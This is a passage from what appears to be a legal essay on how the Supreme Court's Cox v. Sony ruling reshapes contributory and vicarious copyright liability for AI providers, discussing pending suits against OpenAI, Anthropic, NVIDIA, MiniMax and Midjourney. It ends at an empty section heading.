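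Cotropia and Gibson (2026) explain in *Getting Online Copyright Right* that the case law was chaotic in 1998. In their view, Congress wanted to protect companies that met certain conditions while courts worked out when everyone else would be liable. They accept Sotomayor's example of the self-declared pirate but say it applies equally to the power company and a store that sells network cables.

### How much Cox changed

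Supporters of the decision tend to see it as consistent with earlier law, while critics see a break. Band thinks the Court merely enforced *Grokster*. Bloomberg Government's *Copyright Head Chides Supreme Court's 'Shocking' Cox Opinion* (2026) reports that Shira Perlmutter, who heads the US Copyright Office, called it "shocking" to discard decades of law with so little analysis. Bercu (2026) responded in *The Register of Copyrights Is Wrong About Cox v. Sony* that the ruling neither endorsed piracy nor gutted copyright law.

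Ochoa's assessment falls between these. The statement that a company is not liable merely for serving the public while knowing that some customers will infringe is close to the holding in *Sony*, with "service" in place of "product". The word "only" makes a larger change. Inducement and the lack of a lawful use were each already sufficient for liability, but now a copyright owner must prove one of them. Ochoa expects such a clear rule to be fairly easy to apply but is unsure whether lower courts will apply it as written.

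David Nimmer, who co-wrote the 2007 study and a leading copyright treatise, asks in the introduction to *Contributory Copyright Infringement in a Post-Cox World* whether the decision "as a practical matter will produce revolutionary results" (quoted in Copyhype, 2026). He sets out to define what would count as revolutionary, examine the past cases, and then apply the new standard to future claims.

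*Kalem*, *Sony* and *Grokster* would all come out the same way after *Cox*. Napster might still lose if the record companies could prove that it had encouraged infringement, but not on the ground that it knew of specific files and failed to act. The "simple measures" test from *Perfect 10* looks hardest to save, because it relies on knowledge and inaction, which the *Cox* majority rejected as a basis for liability. In April 2026 the Supreme Court vacated a Fifth Circuit decision that had applied a similar test to another internet provider, Grande, and told the lower court to reconsider. Judged by these cases, *Cox* greatly changed the law that lower courts had been applying but changed little in the Supreme Court's own case law.

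The change may be smaller in practice if copyright owners can win in other ways. Rub (2026), in *The Cox Shock*, thinks inducement and tailoring are both exceptionally hard to prove if courts take the opinion at face value. Ochoa predicts that owners will argue that a company's knowledge of specific infringing material is evidence of inducement, and that they will bring more vicarious claims, which *Cox* did not address. Companies that host users' files still face direct claims, so Ochoa expects them to keep removing material after complaints.

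Trademark law still has a knowledge test. Under *Inwood v. Ives* (1982), a company is liable if it continues to supply a product to someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing a trademark. Ochoa expects defendants to argue that *Cox* undermines this rule too. Until a court agrees, a letter warning a company about infringing T-shirts may carry more legal weight if it concerns the studio's logo than if it concerns the copyrighted character printed beside it.

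### Comparing Cox with an AI provider

According to the majority, Cox could match an internet address to an account, but it could not tell who was using the connection or directly control what they did. Cox received notices only after the downloads were over.

By contrast, a company that hosts an image model can read a request for a picture of Darth Vader, and identify the account that sent it, before generating the picture. Ochoa criticizes the majority for treating a service like a product, even though a service provider has a continuing relationship with its customers and can learn what they are doing. This criticism applies more strongly to an AI provider than to Cox.

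Cotropia and Gibson think the distinction between products and services matters less than whether a company can stop infringement without harming lawful uses. Sprigman (2026), in *Two-and-a-Half Cheers for Cotropia and Gibson on Cox v. Sony*, praises this test but points out that it comes from them, not the Court, whose opinion explains very little. Sony could have prevented infringement only by taking the Betamax off the market. Cox could not reliably tell an infringing transmission from a lawful one. YouTube, by contrast, can review a video that someone has complained about and take it down.

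An AI provider falls somewhere between Cox and YouTube, depending partly on the kind of work. A chatbot company can compare its model's answers with the lyrics of a particular song and block long matches, with little harm to anyone else. An image company has a harder task. It can delete the picture named in a complaint, but the next picture of Darth Vader will have a different pose and background. If it blocks the character altogether, it also blocks parodies and other fair uses.

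Under *Cox*, an AI provider would not be contributorily liable merely because it could easily stop infringement. That ability may make it more culpable in an ordinary sense, but it is neither inducement nor tailoring. Reading a prompt gives the provider knowledge, and failing to block it is inaction, but neither of these is inducement or tailoring either. A general-purpose image generator has many lawful uses, so it is not tailored to infringement. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* takes the same view of AI platforms generally, provided that the company does not market, design or steer its tool toward infringement.

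A copyright owner might object that the provider does more than fail to act, since its model makes the picture. This is a good argument for direct liability, and the provider's power to refuse a prompt or close an account is relevant to vicarious liability. But neither fact shows that the provider wanted the user to infringe. The model responds to a request for Darth Vader in the same way as to a request for a sailboat.

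A provider's failure to prevent infringement might still count against it alongside other evidence. Goldstein notes that the Court in *Grokster* treated the absence of filters as one sign of unlawful purpose, and warns that *Cox* offers companies little comfort if such omissions can still make them liable. If an AI image company advertised with pictures of film characters, and its staff wrote to each other that those characters brought in subscribers, its decision not to filter them would look more deliberate, especially if it already filtered other things. The *Cox* majority also gave the company credit for its warnings and suspensions, which a provider that did nothing could not claim.

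Sotomayor's approach, which only two justices took, would be riskier for AI providers. Cox avoided liability under that approach because it did not know who was infringing. An AI image company, by contrast, might know that one subscriber had drawn several complaints for selling shirts with studio characters, and then receive another request for Darth Vader from the same account. Continuing to serve that subscriber could look like intentional help.

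The developer of an open-weight model is more like Sony than Cox, because it could have prevented all infringing uses only by not releasing the model. The dual-use defense was designed for companies in this position.

### Options for Congress

Congress can change the result because *Cox* interprets a statute. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could write a standard for contributory liability into the Copyright Act, as it did in the Patent Act. Such a law could define material contribution, specify how much knowledge or intent a copyright owner must prove, and list the kinds of evidence that would suffice. Congress could also give companies new reasons to meet the safe harbor's conditions, or make some of those conditions compulsory.

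Perlmutter told a Senate subcommittee on May 12, 2026, that *Cox* had left "a bit of a hole in the law". She suggested that Congress write contributory infringement into the statute or deal directly with infringement through online services, according to *Can Congress Fill the Cox v. Sony-Sized Hole in Copyright Law?* (Donaldson, 2026). She also mentioned no-fault injunctions, which let a court order a company to help stop an infringement without finding that the company did anything wrong.

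A statute that restored the knowledge test would again make it risky for AI providers to ignore a complaint, and could support something like Goodyear's duty of notice-and-revision. It would also encourage cautious companies to block every picture that resembles a famous character, including lawful ones. A no-fault injunction would instead let a court order Midjourney to block a named character without making it pay damages. The company would then face little legal risk before the order, and the court would have to decide how well the block must work.

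Goldstein regards the size of statutory damages awards as the real problem and wants Congress to revise them instead. A $1 billion award over other people's downloads helps explain why the Court wanted to limit contributory liability. With smaller awards, courts could hold more companies liable without threatening to bankrupt them.

Much of the activity in Congress has concerned a narrower measure, *site blocking*, which would require internet providers to cut off access to foreign piracy websites. PYMNTS's *Congress Eyes Unified Pirate Site-Blocking Bill After Supreme Court Copyright Decision* (2026) reported that *Cox* had made such legislation more urgent. Site blocking would do little about a picture that a subscriber makes with an American image generator.

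Band sees no need for Congress to act, and Ochoa doubts that it could agree on a bill that satisfies the major interest groups. Even the site-blocking bill that Representative Zoe Lofgren and Senator Thom Tillis were reportedly preparing was unlikely to pass in 2026. PYMNTS (2026) noted that the midterm elections left little time for a vote and that Tillis was about to retire.

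## Contributory claims against AI companies

Copyright owners often add a contributory claim against an AI company as a fallback, in case a court decides that users make the copies. Before *Cox*, courts in New York and California let several of these claims proceed because the companies allegedly knew, or should have known, about infringement. The claims that have survived since then involve more specific conduct, such as running advertisements showing film characters or writing software to fetch pirated books.

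These are mostly rulings on the pleadings, in which the judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would establish a valid claim. A company that loses at this stage may still win after the parties exchange evidence.

### OpenAI's reason to investigate

The *New York Times*, a group of regional newspapers including the *Daily News*, and the Center for Investigative Reporting sued OpenAI and its investor Microsoft, alleging that the companies' chatbots reproduced their articles almost word for word. The publishers argued that if users were the direct infringers, the two companies had contributed to the infringement by training models on the articles and by shaping what the models would output.

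Judge Stein let this claim proceed in April 2025. In his opinion for the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025), he first considered whether any user had infringed. OpenAI and Microsoft relied on *Matthew Bender v. West* (1998), in which the legal publisher West claimed that buyers of a competitor's CD-ROMs could recreate its arrangement of court opinions. A buyer would have had to retrieve and print every case in West's order, and West could name no one who had done so except its own lawyers. Stein thought the newspapers had offered much more, because the *Times* alone had attached over 100 pages of examples and the complaints described "widely publicized" infringement by users.

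The appeals courts disagreed about what a company had to know. The Ninth Circuit required actual knowledge of specific infringements, or willful blindness to them. The Second Circuit, whose law applied here, required only that a company knew or had reason to know. Stein pointed to press reports that people were using the models to extract copyrighted text, and to statements by OpenAI representatives about internal disagreements over copyright. The *Times* had also told the companies that their tools infringed its work. If all this was true, the companies at least had "reason to investigate and uncover end-user infringement".

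OpenAI and Microsoft also raised the dual-use defense, since the models have many lawful uses. Stein gave three reasons why it did not end the case:

1. *Sony* and *Grokster* had reached the Supreme Court after a trial or a review of the evidence, not on the pleadings.
2. Those decisions did not rule out liability for material contribution, which was the newspapers' theory.
3. Sony's contact with its customers ended at the sale, while OpenAI responds to every prompt. And Sony sold blank copying equipment, while OpenAI had allegedly built its models from the newspapers' articles. Stein compared this to *Kalem*, where the film company supplied the work itself.

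*Cox* has since removed the second reason. The continuing relationship in the third reason also counts for less now, because Cox had one with its subscribers and still won. The comparison with *Kalem* is harder to dismiss, but it may fit direct liability better, because a company that supplies the protected material looks like a copier itself. This is close to Pager's argument about providers that assemble a library.

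Stein (2025), in *Opinion & Order*, applied the same reasoning in December to a suit by Ziff Davis, which owns websites such as CNET and Mashable. He repeated that a plaintiff did not need to show knowledge of specific infringements. On a related claim about missing copyright notices, OpenAI objected that only Ziff Davis's own lawyers or experts had obtained copies of the articles from ChatGPT. Stein answered that if they could do so, it was plausible that other people had too.

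### The filters in Concord v. Anthropic

Concord and seven other music publishers sued Anthropic, alleging that its chatbot, Claude, gave users lyrics from the publishers' songs. Judge Eumi Lee, in California, dismissed the contributory claim in March 2025 but let an amended version proceed in October.

Loeb & Loeb report that, in the first ruling, the judge held that the publishers could not merely allege that unidentified users "might" ask Claude for lyrics. The complaint did not show that any user had infringed or that Anthropic had reason to know of it. This approach was stricter than Stein's, although the publishers, too, had obtained lyrics from Claude themselves.

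By then Anthropic had agreed to keep its existing filters in place, which settled the publishers' request for an injunction over Claude's output. The publishers' amended complaint used Anthropic's filters as evidence against it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2025) lists four allegations about them:

1. Anthropic added filters before the lawsuit because it had detected specific cases in which Claude produced the publishers' lyrics.
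2. While developing and improving the filters, it collected users' prompts and Claude's outputs, some of which contained those lyrics.
3. Whenever a request for the lyrics triggered a filter, Anthropic became aware of that particular prompt.
4. It studied how users tried to get around the filters, and cases in which the filters had failed and Claude had produced infringing text.

Anthropic contested only the knowledge element of the claim. The judge concluded that these allegations, if true, would show that Anthropic had actual knowledge of specific infringements, which satisfied even the Ninth Circuit's stricter standard. The publishers offered four other arguments about knowledge, but the judge did not need them. Anthropic says the allegations about its filters are "not true", and the judge said Anthropic could contest them later.

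The four allegations differ in strength. The third shows only that someone asked for lyrics. If the filter worked, Claude did not provide them and there was no infringement to know about. The first and fourth are better evidence because they concern lyrics that Claude produced. Even so, knowing about a past answer is different from knowing about an infringing file on a server. The Ninth Circuit's "simple measures" test came from cases about material that stayed available until someone removed it, while Anthropic could only try to stop Claude from giving a similar answer to the next user.

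It is also unclear how much a company knows when only its software has processed a prompt. The publishers alleged that Anthropic received a notice each time a filter detected a request, but the judge did not have to decide whether any employee read them.

On this reasoning, a provider that studied how its filters failed could be more exposed to liability than one that had no filters and did not investigate. *Cox* reduces that risk because knowledge alone no longer makes a provider contributorily liable.

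### The newspapers drop their claim

Meta and NVIDIA cited *Cox* in pending cases within days of the decision, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Meta, NVIDIA already cite Supreme Court's decision in Cox Communications* (2026). In June, OpenAI asked Judge Stein for judgment on the newspapers' contributory claims. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times' contributory infringement claims fails under Supreme Court's standard* explains that those claims relied on the older test of knowledge and material contribution.

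The newspapers did not defend the claims and agreed to a dismissal with prejudice, so they cannot bring them again. But the *Times* and the *Daily News* group also asked to add inducement and tailoring claims against Microsoft. Stein refused on August 6, 2026, because they had not shown good cause for the change "at this late stage" (quoted in MLex, *US judge denies motion to amend contributory infringement claims against Microsoft*, 2026). Both theories had been available before *Cox*, and adding them now would have required new evidence about Microsoft's intent.

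The newspapers therefore lost because of timing, and the ruling does not show whether an inducement claim against Microsoft would have worked. Copyright owners who sue now can plead inducement from the start. Ziff Davis may also be able to try again with a different theory. Its claims about newer models, including GPT-5, had been on hold, and Stein dismissed the contributory part of those claims without prejudice, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim*.

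### NVIDIA's scripts and Microsoft's supercomputer

NVIDIA, the chipmaker, appears to be the first AI company to lose a post-*Cox* ruling on tailoring. Its NeMo Megatron Framework is a toolkit that businesses use to build language models. Three authors alleged that the toolkit came with scripts, or short programs, that automatically downloaded and prepared a training dataset called The Pile. The Pile allegedly included about 196,640 books from a pirate library. On this theory, NVIDIA's customers directly infringed when they ran the scripts and copied the books.

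NVIDIA (2026) argued that its framework is a general-purpose platform with many lawful uses, and that the plaintiffs accused it only of knowing what customers could do and failing to prevent it. *Nazemian Supplemental brief re Cox Communications* (2026), filed by the plaintiffs, focused instead on the scripts and compared them to Grokster's file-sharing software.

In May 2026, Judge Jon Tigar sided with the authors suing NVIDIA. Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* reports that he assessed tailoring to infringement by looking at the scripts, which allegedly had no purpose except to speed up infringement. He also accepted that NVIDIA knew what was in The Pile, because it had allegedly trained its own models on the dataset.

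The plaintiffs may find this allegation hard to prove. NVIDIA says it trained one of its own models on parts of The Pile other than the books. If customers could do the same, and copying those parts was lawful, the scripts would have a lawful use. NVIDIA could also argue that its customers' copying was fair use, in which case NVIDIA would not have contributed to any infringement.

Microsoft faces a similar claim from a group of book authors, who say it helped OpenAI infringe by investing billions of dollars and building a "bespoke" supercomputer to train OpenAI's models. The alleged direct infringer here is OpenAI, a provider, and Microsoft is accused of helping as its supplier. After Stein's August ruling, Microsoft asked the newspapers and the book authors to drop their contributory claims against it. The newspapers did, but the book authors refused.

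In a motion filed on September 4, 2026, Microsoft (2026) argues that it tailored the supercomputer to training, not to infringement. The authors say in their own complaint that OpenAI could have trained its models on licensed or public-domain books, and it could have done so on the same supercomputer. Microsoft adds that customizing a product for a buyer is not enough for liability, because the product must lack any substantial lawful use. Stein does not appear to have ruled on the motion as of early December 2026.

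Microsoft's argument is stronger than NVIDIA's. A supercomputer can process any data its operator loads, while NVIDIA's scripts allegedly fetched one particular dataset. The plaintiffs would have to show that training on lawful data was not a substantial use of the machine, and their own complaint makes that difficult.

### A whole model, one feature or a fine-tuned version

The two cases differ partly in what the plaintiffs chose to challenge. NVIDIA's framework would almost certainly pass the dual-use test if the court judged it as a whole, and so would a general image model. Copyright owners will therefore look for a smaller part of the product with fewer lawful uses.

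Tigar's approach has some support in patent law, which *Cox* used as a model. The patent statute covers a component made for infringement, so a seller can be liable for one part without selling the whole machine. It would also be odd if NVIDIA could avoid liability for a script for downloading pirated books by including it in a larger toolkit.

A plaintiff who can choose which part of an AI service the court examines can always find one that seems to serve mainly infringement. Midjourney's ability to draw Darth Vader, for example, has few lawful uses apart from parody and other fair uses. If a court treated that ability as a separate service, Midjourney would come close to offering a service tailored to infringement, and so would any company whose model can draw a famous character. The dual-use defense would then protect very little.

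A sensible limit would be to judge part of a product separately only if the company built it separately and a customer can use it separately. NVIDIA's scripts probably meet this test. So would a button on an image service labeled "put me in a Star Wars scene". A model's general ability to draw Darth Vader would not, because it comes from the same training that lets the model draw a sailboat. No court has adopted this test for AI, and Judge Tigar needed to consider only the scripts.

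The same reasoning could make a fine-tuned model riskier than the model it came from. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of material. Suppose someone downloads an open-weight image model, fine-tunes it on thousands of stills of Darth Vader and offers the result online. Its main use is to make pictures of Darth Vader, and a court might find that the occasional parody is not a substantial use. The person who fine-tuned the model would be the natural defendant in a claim based on tailoring. The original developer released a general-purpose model and could still rely on that model's many other uses.

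Cases are harder when a business fine-tunes a model on a whole genre, such as animated films. Many requests would be for original characters, so the business would have a better dual-use defense than one offering the Darth Vader model, even if its model produced more infringing outputs in total.

### MiniMax's advertisements

MiniMax runs Hailuo AI, a service that makes pictures and short videos from written prompts. In a complaint filed with other studios, Disney (2025) objects to MiniMax describing the service as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". The slogan proves little by itself, since it could mean only that the videos look professional.

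The advertisements are much stronger evidence. The studios alleged that MiniMax promoted Hailuo on WeChat, TikTok and Instagram with AI-generated pictures and videos of their superheroes, and that it paid Instagram users to show off the service with the studios' characters (Loeb & Loeb, *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax*). In May 2026, Judge Stanley Blumenfeld held that this targeted advertising was enough to plead that MiniMax had taken affirmative steps to induce infringement. He found that the studios had plausibly alleged "widespread, intentional acts of direct and secondary infringement" (MLex, *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios*, 2026).

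An advertisement that features a studio's superhero shows customers what they can make with the service, much as Kalem told theaters in its advertising what to do with its film. MiniMax might still argue that it was only demonstrating the quality of its pictures, but it could have done that with its own characters.

As in the Ziff Davis case, the court accepted examples that the plaintiffs' side had produced. The studios' lawyers typed the prompts, and Blumenfeld thought the results plausibly showed that Hailuo "readily produces infringing images when prompted". The studios also alleged that MiniMax continued after they sent a letter documenting the infringement. The letter shows that MiniMax knew about the infringement, but the case differs from Cox because of the advertising.

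### Midjourney's pending motion

In July 2026, Midjourney followed OpenAI in asking for judgment on the contributory claims. MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026) summarizes Midjourney's argument that a provider is not liable merely because some users use its service to infringe, and that the studios do not allege that Midjourney affirmatively encouraged infringement.

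The studios replied in August that their complaints are "replete with allegations" that Midjourney intended to facilitate infringement, according to MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026). Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports that they also said *Cox* allows claims that a company intentionally promoted infringement. Midjourney answered later that month that the studios' allegations were conclusory and relied on the conduct of third parties for which it was not responsible, according to MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026).

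As of early December 2026, Judge John Kronstadt does not appear to have decided the motion, but the case has continued. On September 29, a magistrate judge approved a procedure for Midjourney to copy the training data for versions 4 through 8 of its models to cloud storage controlled by the studios' lawyers, as PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026) reports. That data will probably help the studios more with their direct claims than with inducement, since training on a film does not by itself encourage a subscriber to copy it.

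The studios' best argument for inducement may be the pictures that Midjourney shows to the public. Sterne Kessler's *AI IP Year in Review* notes their allegation that the company uses infringing outputs to attract customers and persuade existing ones to upgrade. If Midjourney's staff chose a subscriber's picture of Darth Vader for a promotional page, that choice was the company's own act, whoever typed the prompt. This would resemble the MiniMax case. If a page automatically displayed whatever subscribers made, Midjourney could more easily argue that it had not encouraged anyone to infringe.

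The studios also allege that Midjourney produces their characters in response to simple prompts that don't name the characters. If a user asks for "a villain from a space movie" and gets Darth Vader, that helps the studios argue that the company is the direct infringer. It is weaker evidence of inducement, because a user who never asked for Darth Vader was not responding to encouragement to copy him.

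### Inducement without advertising

Tigar's ruling against NVIDIA went further than the MiniMax decision. NVIDIA argued that the authors had to show advertising or promotion of infringing uses. Tigar disagreed and treated advertising as only one example of inducement. NVIDIA had allegedly encouraged infringement by writing and distributing code that downloaded copyrighted files.

This is a reasonable reading of *Grokster*, which referred to "other affirmative steps" as well as to clear expression. But the same scripts satisfied both the inducement and tailoring tests. If supplying a useful tool were enough for inducement, a copyright owner could avoid the dual-use defense by calling its sale an inducing act. The ruling makes more sense if it depends on the scripts' narrow purpose, because someone who writes a program to fetch a particular set of pirated books has probably thought about what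 customers will do with it.

In its motion, Microsoft asks for a stricter test, citing *Santora v. Hachette*, a July 2026 decision in New York that dismissed an inducement claim because the plaintiff had not plausibly alleged "purposeful conduct" to encourage infringement. Microsoft says that under that test, giving OpenAI money, computing power and engineering support is not inducement, even if Microsoft knew that OpenAI was training on copyrighted books.

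Most design choices in an image service would fall between NVIDIA's scripts and Microsoft's supercomputer. A menu of suggested prompts that included "Darth Vader" would invite users to make that picture, even if no advertisement mentioned it. A search box that autocompleted "Darth V" would be a less clear invitation, because the suggestion might come from software that predicts common requests. Training a model to draw costumes accurately would be even weaker evidence, because it also improves lawful pictures.

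### Ignored notices

The decision hardest to reconcile with *Cox* involves Twitter, now X, rather than an AI company. The photographer Michael Grecco's company sued Twitter, alleging that it had sent over 100 takedown notices about copies of his photographs and that Twitter did nothing. On March 31, 2026, less than two weeks after *Cox*, a federal court in California let direct, contributory and vicarious claims proceed. The court distinguished *Cox* in a footnote, reasoning that Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement.

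The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) reads the ruling to mean that *Cox* does not protect willful blindness to specific infringement, at least for now. The distinction has a basis in the Supreme Court's opinion, which gave Cox credit for its warnings and suspensions. But these mattered as evidence that Cox had not induced infringement. A company that gives no warnings lacks that evidence but still has not encouraged anyone to infringe. The *Grecco* footnote comes close to restoring the rule that *Cox* rejected, under which knowledge and inaction were enough for liability.

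Other courts may not follow it. In June 2026, X Corp. (2026) renewed its motion to dismiss a similar suit in Tennessee, in which music publishers had started with a material-contribution claim.

Even if *Grecco* survives, it would help a studio less against an image model than against a social network. Grecco's notices identified photographs that Twitter could delete, while a general demand to stop producing Darth Vader concerns pictures that do not exist yet. An AI company that ignored a letter about a particular picture on its own website would be closer to Twitter's position.

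### Missing filters

Copyright owners often point out that an AI company could have blocked their works and chose not to. *Grokster* limits this argument. The commentary on the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *17.21 Secondary Liability* restates *Grokster*'s rule that, without other evidence of intent, the seller of a product with substantial lawful uses is not liable just for failing to stop infringement. Quinn Emanuel's *Today's Decision on Cox Communications v. Sony Music* reads *Cox* the same way.

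A missing filter can therefore support other evidence of intent but cannot replace it. In the MiniMax case, the advertisements suggest that the company wanted customers to make pictures of superheroes, and the lack of a filter for those characters would fit that intent. The same omission would prove little against a company that had never promoted film characters, because it might have wanted to avoid overblocking or might not have thought the filter worth the cost.

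Midjourney's filters for violence and nudity show that it can block some kinds of images, but they don't show that it wanted subscribers to infringe. Blocking nudity may also be technically easier than distinguishing an infringing image of Darth Vader from a parody.

Removing a filter would be worse for a company than never having built one. If Anthropic had switched off a working lyrics filter because users complained, and then announced that Claude could provide full lyrics again, the publishers could cite both decisions as evidence of intent. Before *Cox*, the filters described in the complaint helped the publishers show what Anthropic knew. Under the intent test, Anthropic can cite the same filters as evidence that it was trying to prevent infringement, as Cox did with its warnings.

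## Vicarious liability: control and profit

A provider that discourages infringement can still be vicariously liable for what its users do. The copyright owner must show that a user infringed and that the provider had both the right and ability to supervise the infringing conduct and a direct financial interest in it. The owner need not show that the provider knew about the infringement or intended it. This makes vicarious liability attractive to copyright owners after *Cox*, which raised the standard only for contributory liability.

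### Employers, landlords and dance halls

Vicarious liability grew out of the rule that makes employers liable for harm their employees cause at work. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a parked car, the employer has to pay, even if it trained the driver well and knew nothing about the accident. The employer directs the work and takes the income from it, so the law makes it bear the losses too. If employers were liable only for what they knew about, they could reduce their liability by supervising less.

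Courts later extended the rule to businesses that supervise and profit from people they do not employ. *Sony Music Entertainment v. Cox Communications* (2024), a decision of the US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit, traces this history and treats *Shapiro, Bernstein v. H.L. Green* (1963) as the landmark music case. In *Shapiro*, the Second Circuit contrasted a landlord with the owner of a dance hall. The landlord does not supervise the tenant and collects the same rent whether or not the tenant infringes, whereas the dance hall owner controls the premises, and the band's unlicensed songs bring in paying customers.

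H.L. Green ran department stores in which another company sold records, some of them bootlegs. The court thought Green was more like the dance hall owner because Green had the final right to supervise the record seller and its staff and took a percentage of every sale, legitimate or not.

In *Fonovisa v. Cherry Auction* (1996), the Ninth Circuit relaxed the profit requirement. Vendors at a flea market sold counterfeit recordings. The operator took no commission on the sales, but customers paid it for admission, parking and food. The court held that this was enough to state a claim because the cheap recordings were a "draw" for customers. Another appeals court held a supplement company liable for its distributors' use of infringing photographs in advertisements, because the advertisements helped its sales and it could control the distributors.

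### Napster, Google and Visa

Napster lost on vicarious as well as contributory liability in 2001. Its service was free, but the Ninth Circuit reasoned that its future revenue depended on attracting more users, and pirated music attracted them. Napster also had control, because it had reserved the right to close accounts and could search its index of file names. It could not check the music itself, so the court limited its responsibility to the index, which Napster had to police to the fullest extent.

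The court also held that the dual-use defense does not apply to vicarious liability, so the provider of an image generator cannot defend against a vicarious claim by pointing to the generator's many lawful uses.

Two Ninth Circuit decisions from 2007 limited what counts as control. The photo publisher Perfect 10 sued Google over its search results and Visa for processing payments to websites that sold unauthorized copies. Creative Commons' *Style, Copyright, and Generative AI Part 2* explains that both companies won on this point because they could not directly control the websites. Google could remove a link and Visa could stop handling payments, but the websites could still display the photographs.

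Disney was the defendant in a more recent case. A contractor on one of its films used another company's facial motion capture software, and a jury found Disney vicariously liable. The trial judge overturned the verdict, finding too little evidence that Disney had the practical ability to control the contractor. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in September 2025, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Rearden, LLC v. Walt Disney Pictures* (2025). Disney could end the contract over copyright infringement, and its representatives attended the sessions where the contractor used the software. The contributory claim had already failed because the software's owner could not show that Disney knew of the infringement.

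### Who can control the use of a model

A company that hosts an image model has more direct control than Google or Visa had, because its own servers make the picture and it can refuse the request. Its control ends when the subscriber downloads the picture. Midjourney might therefore be vicariously liable for the copy but not for the T-shirts, because it cannot stop anyone from selling them and earns nothing from the sales.

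In 2023, Creative Commons took the opposite view, arguing that Midjourney and Stable Diffusion are in the same position as Google and Visa. Its reason was that users can recreate a protected work with generic words, and no provider can block every such prompt without also blocking lawful ones. This is a good argument against expecting a provider to stop all infringement. It is less convincing as evidence that a hosting provider has no control, since Napster could not catch every infringing file either.

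Control is more divided when a user reaches the model through a deployer's product. The T-shirt shop from the earlier example is much like H.L. Green's department store. The shop sets the rules of its website, prints the shirts and takes a margin on each one. The model provider receives the prompts and can refuse them, but it may not know which customer sent them, and it can't inspect the shirts.

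The provider could compare itself to Visa and argue that cutting off the shop would reduce infringement only indirectly, but the provider's servers make every picture, while Visa never copied the photographs. After *Rearden*, the provider would also find it harder to deny control if its contract lets it review the shop's prompts and end the contract over infringement, especially if its staff do review them.

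The developer of an open-weight model is much less exposed to vicarious liability than a provider that hosts its own model, since the developer's license may give it a legal right to object to infringement but little practical ability to prevent it once others have the weights.

### Whether filtering is supervision

Anthropic did not dispute control, so the ruling that let the music publishers' vicarious claim against it proceed leaves open whether the ability to filter counts as the ability to supervise. Midjourney does dispute control. Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* reports that Midjourney says it cannot actively police tens of millions of users and relies on notices from copyright owners. The studios answer that Midjourney already blocks nudity and violence.

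The studios' argument is strong for requests that name a character, because a filter that rejects "Darth Vader" prevents the copying. But the same filter also blocks parodies. Midjourney can control whether its model draws Darth Vader more easily than it can control whether anyone infringes, because it would have to guess what a subscriber planned to do with a picture. H.L. Green, by contrast, could have asked the record seller for proof that the records were licensed.

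If filtering counts as supervision, a better filter could strengthen the copyright owner's case. The music publishers could have cited Anthropic's lyrics filters as proof that the company could control what users received. A provider with no filters might argue that it lacked that control, and *Napster* supports this argument somewhat, because the court looked at the system as Napster had built it. The argument would probably fail for a hosted model, since any company that receives prompts can reject some of them.

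A provider can answer that it used the control it had. Under the Supreme Court's rule in *Grokster*, a company is vicariously liable if it profits from infringement "while declining to exercise a right to stop or limit it", and a company with a good filter is exercising that right. But under *Napster*, a company must exercise it to the fullest extent. If a filter stops 99 of 100 attempts to get a song's lyrics, the song's owner can argue that Anthropic should have stopped the last one too.

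Statutory damages make this worse because courts award them per work, so one leaked copy of a song exposes the provider to the same range as 100 copies would. The filter might lead a court to choose a lower figure within that range, and it might help the provider avoid a finding of willfulness. But it would reduce the number of awards only if it protected some works completely.

A better rule would make liability depend on whether the provider took reasonable steps with the tools available. This rule would bring vicarious liability close to negligence, and no court appears to have adopted it for AI.

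### Fees, subscriptions and free use

Direct profit is easiest to show when a provider charges for each request. An image service that charges five cents per picture earns five cents from a picture of Darth Vader, much as H.L. Green took a share of each bootleg sale in *Shapiro*. It did not matter there that the store earned the same percentage on legitimate records.

When a provider charges a flat subscription fee, the copyright owner usually has to show that infringement attracted or kept customers. A 1998 Senate report, which courts still quote, explained that flat fees ordinarily do not count as direct profit, but may "where the value of the service lies in providing access to infringing material". America Online (AOL) benefited from this rule in 2004. Its subscribers could reach a forum with infringing material, but there was no evidence that anyone joined for that material or left when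 it disappeared.

Cox won on the same issue. The record companies had persuaded the trial judge that Cox profited from infringement by keeping infringing customers for their monthly fees. The Fourth Circuit rejected this in 2024. Its test, quoted in IP Update's *Yo-Ho-No Vicarious Liability for Online Piracy Without Financial Benefit*, is whether "a causal relationship exists" between the infringement and the company's gain. Cox would have collected the same fees if all its subscribers had stopped infringing, as National Law Review explains, and its reluctance to lose customers showed only that it profited from selling internet access. The record companies also argued that piracy was a draw, but the court found too little evidence that customers had chosen Cox or stayed with it in order to infringe.

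Midjourney's pricing falls between flat and per-request. A subscriber on the cheapest plan pays $10 whether or not the pictures show film characters, but someone who uses up the monthly allowance may buy a larger plan. Cox also charged more for faster connections and still won, so the studios will probably need evidence that their characters attract subscribers. Midjourney's records could provide some, for instance if new customers often ask for superheroes on their first day.

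The copyright owner must show that its own works attracted customers. In *Perfect 10 v. Giganews* (2017), a company that charged for access to online discussion groups avoided liability because it was not clear that Perfect 10's photographs had drawn customers to the service. This requirement favors the owners of famous works. Disney can plausibly claim that people pay Midjourney to make pictures of Darth Vader, but an obscure illustrator would struggle to show that anyone subscribed because of their drawings, even if the model copied them more closely.

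A company can profit directly from infringement even if its service is free, as Napster's was. Suppose Shane used a free version of the chatbot when he asked for a love song. Taylor Swift's publisher could argue that free users help the company grow and that some of them later pay. But Shane did not choose the chatbot to get "Love Story", and the company would still have gained him as a user if the chatbot had written an original song. Most developers of free open-weight models have an even weaker connection to any particular infringement.

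### The claim against Anthropic

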